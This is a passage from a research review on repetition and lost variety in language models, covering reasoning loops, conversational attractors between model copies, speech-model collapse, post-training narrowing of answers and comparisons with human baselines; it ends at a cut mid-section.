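Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which an error in learning could produce a loop. The first starts with a step that is hard for the student model to learn. Suppose n kinds of situation are equally common in the training text, and each has a different right next step. In the training text, the right step comes next with probability 1 − p, and an easy step that is available everywhere, such as restating a known fact, comes next with probability p. A model that can't distinguish the situations must use the same probabilities in all of them, and training pushes these towards the overall frequencies.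 The easy step keeps its probability of p, while each of the n right steps gets (1 − p)/n.

Let p be 0.3 and n be 5. The teacher takes the right step with probability 0.7, so greedy decoding would always move it forward. The student cannot distinguish the right step from four others and divides the 0.7 among all five, giving each 0.14. The easy step, at 0.3, is now the most likely choice, even though the student has its probability right. This happens whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is about 2.3 here, so confusing three steps would be enough.

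If the easy step leads back to an earlier point, the student will reach the hard choice again. If its probabilities depended only on its current position, it would step back every time. This loop would not be self-reinforcing, because the probabilities would stay the same from one round to the next.

Transformers can use all of their earlier output, so the researchers checked whether a real one would behave like this. They trained an 85-million-weight model from scratch on walks through small maps. Each map had a start, a hub and five branches of equal length, one of which ended at the goal. In the training walks, each move went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. The hard step was choosing a branch at the hub, because each point on a branch then led to only one other.

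Under greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. Some of its walks eventually left the hub, but the idealized student's never would. When the researchers shortened the branches, the model learned to pick the right one and the looping almost disappeared. Higher temperatures also got it to leave the hub, but didn't improve its knowledge of which branch to take.

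### The same wrong turn

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the task, each training walk followed a random branch to its end, returning to the start to pick at random again if the goal wasn't there. A model that learned this perfectly would give each branch a probability of 0.2 at the start. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, by perhaps 0.05 for a given branch. These errors would do little harm if they varied randomly between visits, because greedy decoding would try different branches.

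Instead, the model ranked the same branch first on consecutive visits to the hub 80% of the time. On average, the most-visited branch in a greedy walk received almost twelve visits, and the model reached the goal in only 44% of tests.

Self-reinforcement could explain this, since each choice stays in the context and may make the same choice more likely on the next visit. To check, Pipis and colleagues looked at the branch that the model ranked second, which greedy decoding doesn't take. It kept its rank on 60% of consecutive visits, compared with roughly 20% if the model had ranked the five branches afresh each time. A preference can therefore persist without the model acting on it. The first choice persisted more than the second. Copying may account for some of that difference, but the experiment can't measure how much.

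The training data also mattered. When the researchers changed the training walks to slightly favour unvisited branches, the model stopped revisiting branches under greedy decoding and reached the goal every time. It had the same access to its history as before, but had learned to use it to avoid repetition.

OpenThinker3-1.5B showed a similar pattern on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake that implied one of the digits had to be zero, which the problem rules out. It wrote that this was a contradiction, restarted the analysis and made the same mistake. It repeated this cycle about five more times, until it made a different mistake that ended the loop.

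### Feedback as a catalyst

When a loop starts in a real chain of thought, the model's probabilities look fairly normal. They become more extreme as the text repeats, much as they did when Xu and colleagues pasted copies of a sentence into a context. Pipis and colleagues call this effect a catalyst because it makes a loop harder to leave, regardless of what started the loop.

They used the maps to separate the loop from the catalyst, training the model with and without added examples in which a walk bounced between the start and the hub. These made up one in a thousand training examples, too few to have a noticeable effect early in a walk. But once the model trained on them began to loop, its probability of returning to the start rose towards 1. Without these examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

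Both models looped, but only one became more likely to repeat the step because it had already taken it. An observer would have trouble telling them apart from the output alone. Language models train on many repetitive documents, so real reasoning models probably have this tendency too. It is harder to say how often it turns a brief stall into an endless loop, because no one can list every possible next step in a mathematical argument and track its probability, as one can on a map with five branches.

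### Meaning repeats before wording

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) give self-reinforcement a larger role. They describe a reasoning loop as a trap in which the text a model has written becomes a premise for writing it again. To study these loops, they assembled 700 problems that tend to cause them, including long divisions, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs.

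They found two kinds of loop. Numerical loops, in which a model repeats a string of digits, occurred in base models, ordinary assistants and reasoning models. Statement loops, in which it repeats sentences, were mostly limited to reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B entered a statement loop on 45% of the problems, while none of the open base models or ordinary assistants did so on more than 3%. Commercial models from 2025 looped less often. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each entered a statement loop on 0.3% of the problems and a numerical loop on 4 to 5%.

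In statement loops, the meaning began to repeat before the wording did. Duan and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters by similarity. The sequence of clusters started to cycle while the wording still varied. This phase tended to follow an impasse, in which the model kept making new attempts without finding a solution. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually common. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 non-looping outputs, such words were most common just before the exact repetition began.

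OpenThinker3-1.5B had done something similar on the letter problem, explaining the sorting rule in several ways before it began repeating one sentence. Both papers therefore describe a model that first fails to make progress and then starts copying. This fits Mahaut and Franzon's proposal that a loop can start by one mechanism and continue by another, although their models were continuing ordinary prose.

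Duan and colleagues suggest that attention keeps a loop going. The model they examined attended mainly to the start of the text and to its latest 128 tokens. As repetition filled the recent text, the repeated tokens drew a growing share of attention, which would make them still more likely to recur. This account is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether changing the attention pattern would end the loop. A looping model has repeated text in its recent context whatever caused the loop, so the pattern alone doesn't show that attention sustains it. The earlier experiments that switched off attention heads and neurons are stronger evidence that copying mechanisms contribute.

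The two papers differ on whether model size affects looping. Duan and colleagues report no significant relation between looping and either size or distillation, and note that one distilled model with only eight billion weights was quite stable. But their totals combine statement loops and numerical loops. In the Qwen3 family, statement loops fell from 10% to 4% of problems between the 8-billion and 32-billion versions, while numerical loops rose from 19% to 26%. Statement loops also became less common with size among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, falling from 45% to 36%. Within a family, larger models seem less prone to repeating sentences. Differences between families are harder to interpret because their training differs in many ways.

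### Two copies in conversation

A model's output can also come back to it through a conversation partner. When two copies of a model talk, each receives the other's replies as user messages. Researchers call this setup self-play, and the whole conversation comes from one model.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) asked whether conversations between language models settle into predictable patterns. In mathematics, an attractor is a state or set of states that a changing system approaches from many starting points. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, telling one participant to support a statement and the other to oppose it. The models, mostly small commercial or open ones, debated copies of themselves and one another.

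Ko and Geiping converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so the result reflected the manner of the reply more than its subject. The self-play debates started in the same area of the embedding space, but each model's debates moved towards a separate region over the turns. The models also separated when the participants had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

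One of their statistics is weaker evidence than it seems. To show that the regions are separate, they divide the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and report a ratio above one for every model. But that distance already includes the spread of both models' replies, so the ratio can't fall below one. Two models with identical distributions of replies would score two, and half the models scored less than that. The repeated runs are better evidence that the regions are real.

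The endpoint depends on the model, so its defaults matter, but it also depends on which model it is talking to. When two different models talked to each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than the replies they gave in self-play. The effect varied a lot between pairs. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came no closer.

Some models were also influenced more than others. Ko and Geiping drew a line from each model's self-play endpoint to its partner's and measured how far the model moved along that line in a mixed debate. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27%. These figures probably overstate the influence. If a self-play debate ends unusually far from the partner's region, the next debate will tend to end nearer to it by chance alone. The comparison of distances between pairs doesn't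 have this problem. Changes in style are also evidence of some real influence. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more with it than with copies of themselves.

The mixed debates show that the other speaker's text changes a model's replies. In self-play, that text comes from a copy of the model, so it probably pushes the conversation in a direction the model already favours. A slow drift over 20 turns fits this explanation, but debates also normally change between the opening statement and the conclusion.

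### Spiritual bliss

Anthropic reported the best-known conversational attractor in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes how it tested the models. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few words. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

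One explanation, which Ko and Geiping take from the blogger Scott Alexander, is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. A toy calculation shows how such feedback could combine with a model's defaults. Suppose a model's replies have a warmth score of 1 by default, and feedback adds 0.8 times the score of the previous message. If the first message scores 0, the next replies score 1, 1.8 and 2.44, and the scores eventually level off at 5. If the first message scores 10, the scores fall towards 5.

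The model's default is 1, and it reaches 5 only because its earlier replies come back to it. An experimenter who ran this conversation many times would always see it end at 5 and might mistake that for the default. If the model is instead paired with one that has a default of 0 and responds to its partner in the same way, they settle at about 2.8 and 2.2, much closer to each other than the 5 and 0 they reach in self-play.

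The example also shows that feedback doesn't always make behaviour more and more extreme. In Ko and Geiping's debates with neutral roles, the models' stated opinions settled at different levels on a five-point scale, with Grok 4.1 remaining on the supportive side and Claude Haiku below the midpoint.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for spiritual bliss in newer models. They gave two copies of a model an open-ended prompt with no task, started the exchange with "Hello!" and let it run for 60 messages. They did this five times with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual or symbolic stage in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier stages.

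The pattern therefore occurs in more than one company's models, but not every time two copies of a model talk freely. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that it reflects the dynamics of dialogue more than any particular model. But the conversations without the pattern also ran for 60 messages between identical copies, so dialogue alone can't produce it. The four models that reached it may have similar defaults, since current models share training data and methods, as Lopez-Sola and colleagues note.

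The measurement also leaves some doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, assigned each stretch of conversation to one of six ordered stages, the last of which were spiritual and symbolic. Because the scale was built around this progression, it is good at detecting it but may miss convergence on something else.

The researchers also gave the models questionnaires about their views of the world, sometimes after the opening prompt alone and sometimes after the prompt and a finished conversation. The conversation changed more answers than the prompt did, so earlier dialogue has some effect of its own on later responses. This doesn't establish that it causes the drift towards bliss. To test that, one could replace the latest messages in a half-finished conversation with neutral ones of the same length and see whether it still drifts that way.

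### Inserting a word

In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) changed the conversation partway through. They tested Moshi and PersonaPlex, two full-duplex speech models, which listen and talk at the same time. Both models produce output 12.5 times a second, even when silent, and keep only about the last four minutes in context. When the researchers played them one side of recorded human conversations for up to an hour, Moshi became repetitive in 65% of runs and PersonaPlex in 90%. Both eventually produced gibberish in every run.

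To test whether a model's recent words cause repetition, Kim and colleagues took 20 conversations for each model and stopped them at least 30 seconds before the repetition began. They then forced the model to say "purple", a word it had not used in the previous two minutes, between 0 and 32 times. Finally, they let the model speak freely for 20 seconds and counted how often it used the word.

Without the insertion, neither model said "purple". PersonaPlex used the word more with each increase in the number of insertions, and after 32 insertions it made up 28.4% of everything PersonaPlex said. In Moshi, it stayed below 10% however many insertions there were.

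Because the versions of each conversation were identical up to the insertion, the inserted words must have caused the difference. "Purple" entered the context as part of the models' own speech, although they had not generated it. This is good evidence for self-reinforcement. It is stronger than the observation, which Kim and colleagues also made in PersonaPlex, that a favourite word can become more common before a loop begins. However, all the conversations came from runs that later turned repetitive, so they may have been unusually susceptible. Twenty seconds is also too short to show whether a few extra uses of a word would grow into a lasting loop.

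Another experiment in the same paper found that deleting the first entry in a model's cache can cause repetition, independently of any favourite words. A transformer uses this cache to store intermediate results for each earlier position so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Moshi and PersonaPlex delete the oldest entries as new ones arrive. When Kim and colleagues made the models always keep the first entry, the share of Moshi's runs without repetition rose from 35% to 90%, even though nothing in this experiment discouraged the model from reusing recent words.

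The first entry seems to matter because the models rely on it heavily. In one PersonaPlex conversation, it received about a third of all attention at first and over 60% after the other early entries were gone. Kim and colleagues think the models never learned to work without it because each chunk of speech used in training began with an empty cache. They confirmed that chunks begin this way in Moshi's public fine-tuning code, but not in its original training or in PersonaPlex's. If they are right, much of Moshi's repetition came from losing an entry it had always had in training, and the model's own words then made the problem worse. Making recently used words less likely, without altering the cache, also prevented Moshi's repetition, so either intervention could interrupt the process.

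### When an agent repeats an action

Agents are models that act through other software, for example by playing a game or editing files, and they usually keep a record of their actions in the context. If an agent in a game keeps trying a locked door, it may be copying its earlier attempts from that record. It may also be making the same choice again because it is in the same situation, as the model with the maps did when it kept returning to one branch.

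An experimenter could distinguish these by restarting the agent at the door with an empty record. If it tried the door just as often, its earlier attempts would not be needed to explain the behaviour. The experimenter could also add attempts the agent never made to the record, which would be equivalent to inserting "purple".

Unlike a repeated word, the record of an action normally includes its result. After ten failed attempts to open the door, the context contains ten examples of trying it, but also strong evidence that it won't open. An agent that used this evidence well would become less likely to try again. If adding failed attempts made another attempt more likely, the tendency to copy would be outweighing the evidence.

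## Do trained assistants give less varied answers than the models they are built from?

Starting a new conversation ends a loop, but it doesn't change which joke a model is most likely to tell first, because that depends on the weights. Researchers widely blame post-training for such defaults, since assistants seem to vary their answers less than base models do.

In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training, makes answers less varied. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Models trained with RLHF gave less varied answers than models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, both to a single prompt and across different prompts. Later studies attributed a loss of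 variety in stories to direct preference optimization (DPO) and a loss in reasoning to SFT. These studies looked at different tasks, so they could all be right.

### One model family, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues tracked the loss of variety across 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with seven billion weights. One was the base model, three were successive stages of the Think route, and six were RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The other three came from the Instruct route, which produces an assistant that answers without first writing out its reasoning.

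The researchers used 15 tasks, including summaries, computer programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and used embeddings to compare their meanings. For the Think models, they removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers. The recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0, so using 0.6 for every model probably made the base model look less varied than it normally is.

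The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, in percentage points averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished assistants. Sixteen answers from an assistant were therefore less varied than two completely different answers. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the effective number was 1.3.

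SFT removed the most variety on both routes, but on the Instruct route a second round of SFT restored some of it. That route began with the Think model after SFT, when it had 38% of the base model's variety left. The second round, on about 2.2 million examples, raised this to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues think variety rose because the new examples came from a wider range of sources, whereas only two models had written the Think examples. That is plausible, but the Instruct examples also left out the reasoning and taught the model to call other software, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

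DPO removed much more variety on the Instruct route than on the Think route, possibly because the Think model had little left before DPO. Both routes ended with about the same amount of variety. The training data seems to have affected when variety was lost more than how much remained.

The RL-Zero result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning hardly narrows a model's answers, because these models had improved very little. With greedy decoding, they solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, about as many as the base model and far fewer than the finished Think model. Another language model preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time. A model that training has barely changed will keep most of its variety. On the Instruct route, where the model entered the last stage as a working assistant, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K.

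### More words, fewer ideas

The finished assistants often used more varied wording than the base model, even though their answers were closer to one another in meaning. To measure variety of wording, Karouzos and colleagues counted the different sequences of one to five tokens in the answers and divided by the number they would expect from random text of the same length. On a set of story prompts, this score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think model, while the average distance in meaning between two stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

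These measures can move in opposite directions because the same story can be told in many ways. One answer might be about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter from her dead husband, and another about a widow on a rocky island who discovers a note her late husband left behind. The two may not share a single five-word sequence, but they give the reader only one idea for a story. Some of the rise in the wording score may also occur because base models tend to repeat themselves within an answer, which lowers their count of different sequences.

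The same gap between wording and meaning appears when researchers compare assistants with people. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares comments that teachers and six language models wrote on student essays. The models' comments were 27% to 50% more similar to one another than the teachers' were. This rose to between 48% and 59% after the researchers masked superficial variation, so more of the models' variety than the teachers' had been superficial. The models also relied more on a few kinds of comment. For example, 56% of their comments corrected something, compared with 25% of the teachers'.

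Embeddings can also make answers look more alike than they are. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, the Think model's answers varied 78% less in meaning than the base model's. Yet the contradiction classifier found more contradiction than agreement among the Think model's answers, whereas agreement was more common among the Instruct model's. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think model's answers presented several points of view in similar language or were simply inconsistent.

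### Lost errors and lost variety

Some of the variety in a base model's answers consists of mistakes. If a model gets a sum right half the time and gives a different wrong answer each time it fails, training it to be right will make its answers less varied, and that loss of variety does no harm.

Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks where a program can check the answers to separate the variety lost by removing errors from the variety lost among correct answers. They measured the average distance in meaning among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. Suppose that training reduces the first distance from 0.30 to 0.10 and the second from 0.15 to 0.05. The researchers would count the fall of 0.10 among correct answers, which is half of the total fall of 0.20, as a genuine narrowing and attribute the rest to the removal of errors.

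The result depended on the task. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, 83% of the loss of variety remained after incorrect answers were excluded. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on two sets of programming problems. Post-training therefore reduced variety in code largely by removing incorrect answers, but on the other tasks it also removed much of the variety among correct ones.

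The split is only approximate. Measuring the distance between correct answers requires at least two of them, and a weak model may not produce two for the hardest problems. The base model's results may therefore come from easier problems than the assistants' results.

No program can check a story, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to compare the assistants' stories with the base model's. It picked the assistants' stories more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of stories was only about 2.6 for the assistants, compared with 6.9 for the base model. An assistant is therefore the better choice for a user who wants one good story, but it may not be for a user who wants ten different ones.

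### Does written reasoning narrow the answers?

Writing out a chain of thought might steer the Think models towards the same conclusion each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, so the model went straight to its answer.

Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on a set of geometry problems, but the answers were about as similar as before. This was true after every stage of training. Stories became slightly more varied, with the average distance rising by 0.046, but the gap between the base model and the Think model was 0.34. Writing out the reasoning therefore can't account for much of the lost variety, most of which must come from what the models learned in training.

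The test has limits. The developers had trained these models to reason first, so an empty reasoning section put them in an unfamiliar situation. The researchers compared only final answers, and a model may reach the same answer through different reasoning. The result also doesn't show that training on written reasoning was harmless, because suppressing the reasoning later doesn't undo that training.

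The experiment also compared how much the models gained from majority voting, in which a program takes the most common of several answers. Voting raised the base model's score on GSM8K by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model was usually right on a single attempt and had little room to improve. On a set of algebra problems, however, the Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model both got about 49% right on a single attempt. Voting added 7 points for the Think model and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as varied.

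Scattered errors are a more likely explanation than varied wording in correct solutions, because voting counts only final answers. If the RL-Zero model's errors were also more varied, no single wrong answer could collect many votes. Voting lowers accuracy when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every model's majority answer was less accurate than a single attempt.

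### Favourites already present in the base model

Post-training may also bring out preferences that the base model already had. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had base models complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same text, 87% of Llama's answers compared time to a river, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's compared it to a thief.

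A few words in the style of an assistant were enough to make the models' answers almost as uniform as an assistant's, without any change to their weights. One way to understand this is to think of a base model as having learned from many kinds of writer. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds, each with one favourite metaphor. Without any clue about who is writing, the model's effective number of metaphors is ten. If the context reveals the kind of writer, the number drops to one. Post-training may permanently narrow the model to one kind of writer, as the greeting did for a single reply.

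Fortier and colleagues also trained the Llama base model on about 950 general question-and-answer examples, together with some metaphors. One version of the training set included a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, but the trained model did not use it and wrote about rivers in 48% of its metaphors for time. The training had taught it how to answer such a request, but the river must have come from elsewhere, presumably the base model. A single example was a weak test, though, because the model did learn to use the sandwich metaphor when the researchers repeated it five to seven times.

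This evidence comes from short metaphors on five topics, so it may not apply to longer answers. The base models may also have been trained on text written by earlier assistants, which may be one reason Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge on one metaphor. The most common metaphor sometimes changed between the base model and the finished assistant, so post-training seems to influence which of several existing preferences becomes dominant as well as how strong it is.

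Fortier and colleagues agree with Karouzos and colleagues that much of the narrowing is visible after SFT. They gave Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open family of models, 100 open-ended requests after each stage of post-training. Answers were already very similar after SFT, and the later stages made them only slightly more so. The 23-point loss at DPO on the Instruct route may not conflict with this finding, because it was greatest on summaries and questions about code, which are a small part of what people mean by open-ended requests.

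If a greeting can change a base model's variety this much, there is no single correct figure for how much variety post-training removes. Researchers will find a large loss if they prompt the base model with plain text, and a smaller one if they first make it sound like an assistant.

### Fifty answers from every model

The narrowness of one assistant would matter less if competing assistants tended to give different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. They collected 50 answers from every model they tested to each of 100 open-ended requests from real ChatGPT conversations. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, which allows a fair amount of randomness. The main results cover 25 models.

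A model's 50 answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 79% of the time. Answers from different models were nearly as close, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to describe a line of iPhone cases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

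Switching to another assistant may therefore bring less variety than a user expects. The reasons for the similarity are hard to establish for commercial models because their developers don't publish the training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share data sources or have learned from one another's outputs. They measured finished assistants, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the similarity comes from post-training.

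### How similar are two different ideas?

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what two clearly different answers to the same request would score. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but a random pair might be a phone case slogan and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more alike.

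In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) proposed a harder comparison. They obtained answers from 43 of the original models and looked for pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor about a river and another about a thief. To identify the ideas, they grouped the answers to 50 requests by their embeddings. For 15 of those requests, they also had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label the main idea in each answer.

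Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7. Of these pairs, 20% scored above 0.8 when classified by the language model's labels, and 32% did when classified by the embedding groups. A score above 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that two answers express the same idea, since both may just be short, cheerful replies about time.

This especially weakens the evidence that different models give similar answers. The least similar pairs of models averaged 71% similarity, about the same as two answers with different ideas. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average over 100 requests and the other is a median over at most 50. Still, it suggests that models' answers resemble each other partly because they respond to the same request in a similar style.

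The objection doesn't account for the whole effect. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is roughly two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this difference is real, and it shows that many of the models' answers share an idea. It doesn't show that models repeat ideas more than people do. If a hundred people wrote metaphors about time, some would choose the same one, so their answers would also score higher than a set in which every idea was different.

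### Rivers, thieves and weavers

The best-known result in *Artificial Hivemind* comes from asking language models for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of the answers to two dimensions and plotted them. The answers appeared to form two groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 12 topics, the two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, so they can hide many differences between answers. They then had Claude Fable 5 list what each of the 750 answers about time compared it to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and many other comparisons were rarer. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some answers offered several metaphors. In the original answers that Jiang and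 colleagues had shared, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weavers in only 3.3%.

The answers therefore consisted of one favourite and many rare alternatives, rather than two favourites. If a model already produces a few unusual answers, changing the prompt may be enough to get more of them.

Much of the tail, however, came from answers that listed several metaphors, and five of the 15 models wrote most of these. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used a river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.9. On this point, the criticism corrects the description of the original result, but the concentration remains at least as strong.

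Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics, which included love, food and the internet, so it shows more repetition than a typical topic would. Across all 12, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues had found with older models. The newer models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the high scores are not confined to models from 2024 and 2025.

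The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the one Schaeffer and colleagues quote. Jiang and colleagues had written that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", but the caption now describes two prominent regions in a two-dimensional picture. They call the random pairs a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline". They also put less weight on changes to training than before, presenting them as one part of a broader solution. They do not appear to have published a separate reply to the criticism, and it is unclear whether the criticism prompted the revisions.

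### What would people write?

Whether a model compares time to a river too often depends partly on how often people do. The comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, and many people might choose it if asked for a metaphor about time. A model that used it in 80% of its answers might be exaggerating a human preference or reproducing it fairly accurately. Neither the original study nor the reanalysis can show which, because neither includes human answers to the same requests.

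For a matched baseline, researchers would give the same request to, say, 50 people and collect one answer from each. Asking one person 50 times would be a different test, since that person would remember the earlier answers. The human answers would need to be about as long as the model's, and the researchers would have to measure both sets in the same way. They could also include the base model to see how its extra variety compares with people's. It might be closer to people than the assistant is, or it might be more varied than people because some of its answers make little sense.

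Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts through a crowdsourcing service, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. This problem is likely to affect any new collection of human answers made online, and it would tend to make people's answers look more like those of models.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing a matched baseline. Eight of the researchers answered 100 prompts, such as a request for a riddle or for the name of an African capital. The team also drew ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models at a temperature of 1.0. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user who had seen one answer would gain anything from seeing another, and used it to count the different answers. Over the whole benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.8 different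 answers out of ten, and GPT-4o gave 2.9. The eight people's answers were more varied than those of most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues regard their own answers as a rough lower limit on human variety because they all worked or studied at the same university. That may be right, but they also knew they were building a test of variety, which could have encouraged them to avoid obvious answers. The classifier agreed with human judgements 79% of the time, so small differences between scores mean little.

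Llama 3.2-1B, one of the smallest models, scored highest, with 6.7 different answers out of ten. It did much worse on a second measure that also counted quality, where the somewhat larger Gemma 2-2B came first. Some of a weak model's variety comes from poor answers, as with the base version of Olmo 3.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, used a larger group of people and compared different models' answers with each other. They gave standard creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from different companies. One test asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a fork or trousers. On average, the models' individual answers were about as original as the human ones. But the models' lists were more alike than the people's, with an average distance in meaning of 0.46 between two models' lists and 0.74 between two people's.

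Differences in format could have made the models look more alike, so Wenger and Kenett repeated the comparison with only one-word answers. The distances were 0.85 for people and 0.71 for models, a gap about half as large as before but still clear. They also compared their participants with people who had taken the same tests in person before chatbots were common. Variety was roughly similar in the two groups, so the result is unlikely to depend on participants who secretly used a language model.

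In the published debates studied in *Argument Collapse* (2026), 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 45% for a GPT model that the researchers had explicitly asked for diverse answers. More than a third of the human arguments were repeats, so zero repetition would be the wrong standard. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models' ratings of emotions on a six-point scale correlated more closely with other models' ratings (0.72) than with people's (0.47).

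People's answers are more varied than models' on some measures but not others. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares the vocabulary of people and models in sentence-completion tasks. People spread their answers most evenly over the words they used, but were only average on a measure of how much a few common words dominated. They seem to have used a broad vocabulary while often mentioning the same obvious things.

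The survey answers in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) show how much length can affect how similar answers appear. The survey asked how drone operators should handle people's data. Answers from language models had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for human answers. But the typical model answer was 31 words long and mentioned four themes, while the typical human answer was 12 words long and mentioned one. Two long answers that each cover four themes are likely to overlap even when, as in this survey, the models as a group raise more themes than people do. People kept returning to a few concerns, such as having their data deleted.

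## How does repetition in training data make a stock answer the default?

A model may compare time to a river because the text it learned from often does. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both adjust the model's weights to make the training examples as probable as possible, an approach called maximum likelihood. An answer that recurs in the examples therefore becomes more probable, which makes other answers less probable.

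### Matching the proportions

Suppose that a training set contains the same prompt many times, with a river in 80% of the answers and a thief in the other 20%. If the model gives the river a probability of p, its average loss per answer, which training tries to reduce, is

L(p) = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p).

The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.50 when p is 0.8 and 0.93 when p is 0.99. It is lowest when p is exactly 0.8. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's logit is the model's probability for that answer minus the answer's share of the examples, so training raises the river's probability when it is below 80% and lowers it when it is above.

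A flexible enough model therefore copies the skew in its data without adding to it, but decoding can exaggerate it. At a temperature of 0.5, the river's probability rises from 80% to 94%, and greedy decoding chooses it every time. This isn't feedback, because the developer chose the examples before training began and the model's own outputs aren't added to them.

Most real fine-tuning prompts appear only once, with one answer, so giving that answer all the probability would minimize training loss. A model can get close to this by training on the same example many times. In a single pass, it mostly learns from what similar prompts have in common, so its probabilities depend mainly on how common each answer is across a whole group of prompts, such as all requests for a metaphor.

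Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested whether the variety of a model's output depends on the variety of its fine-tuning data. They picked sets of about 200,000 stories from a collection of short synthetic stories labelled by topic. Each set covered 5, 14 or 48 topics equally. They then fine-tuned a model with 2.5 billion weights on each set. Models trained on fewer topics wrote stories with less varied topics. The sets were the same size, so the amount of training can't explain the difference.

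### Passages that appear many times

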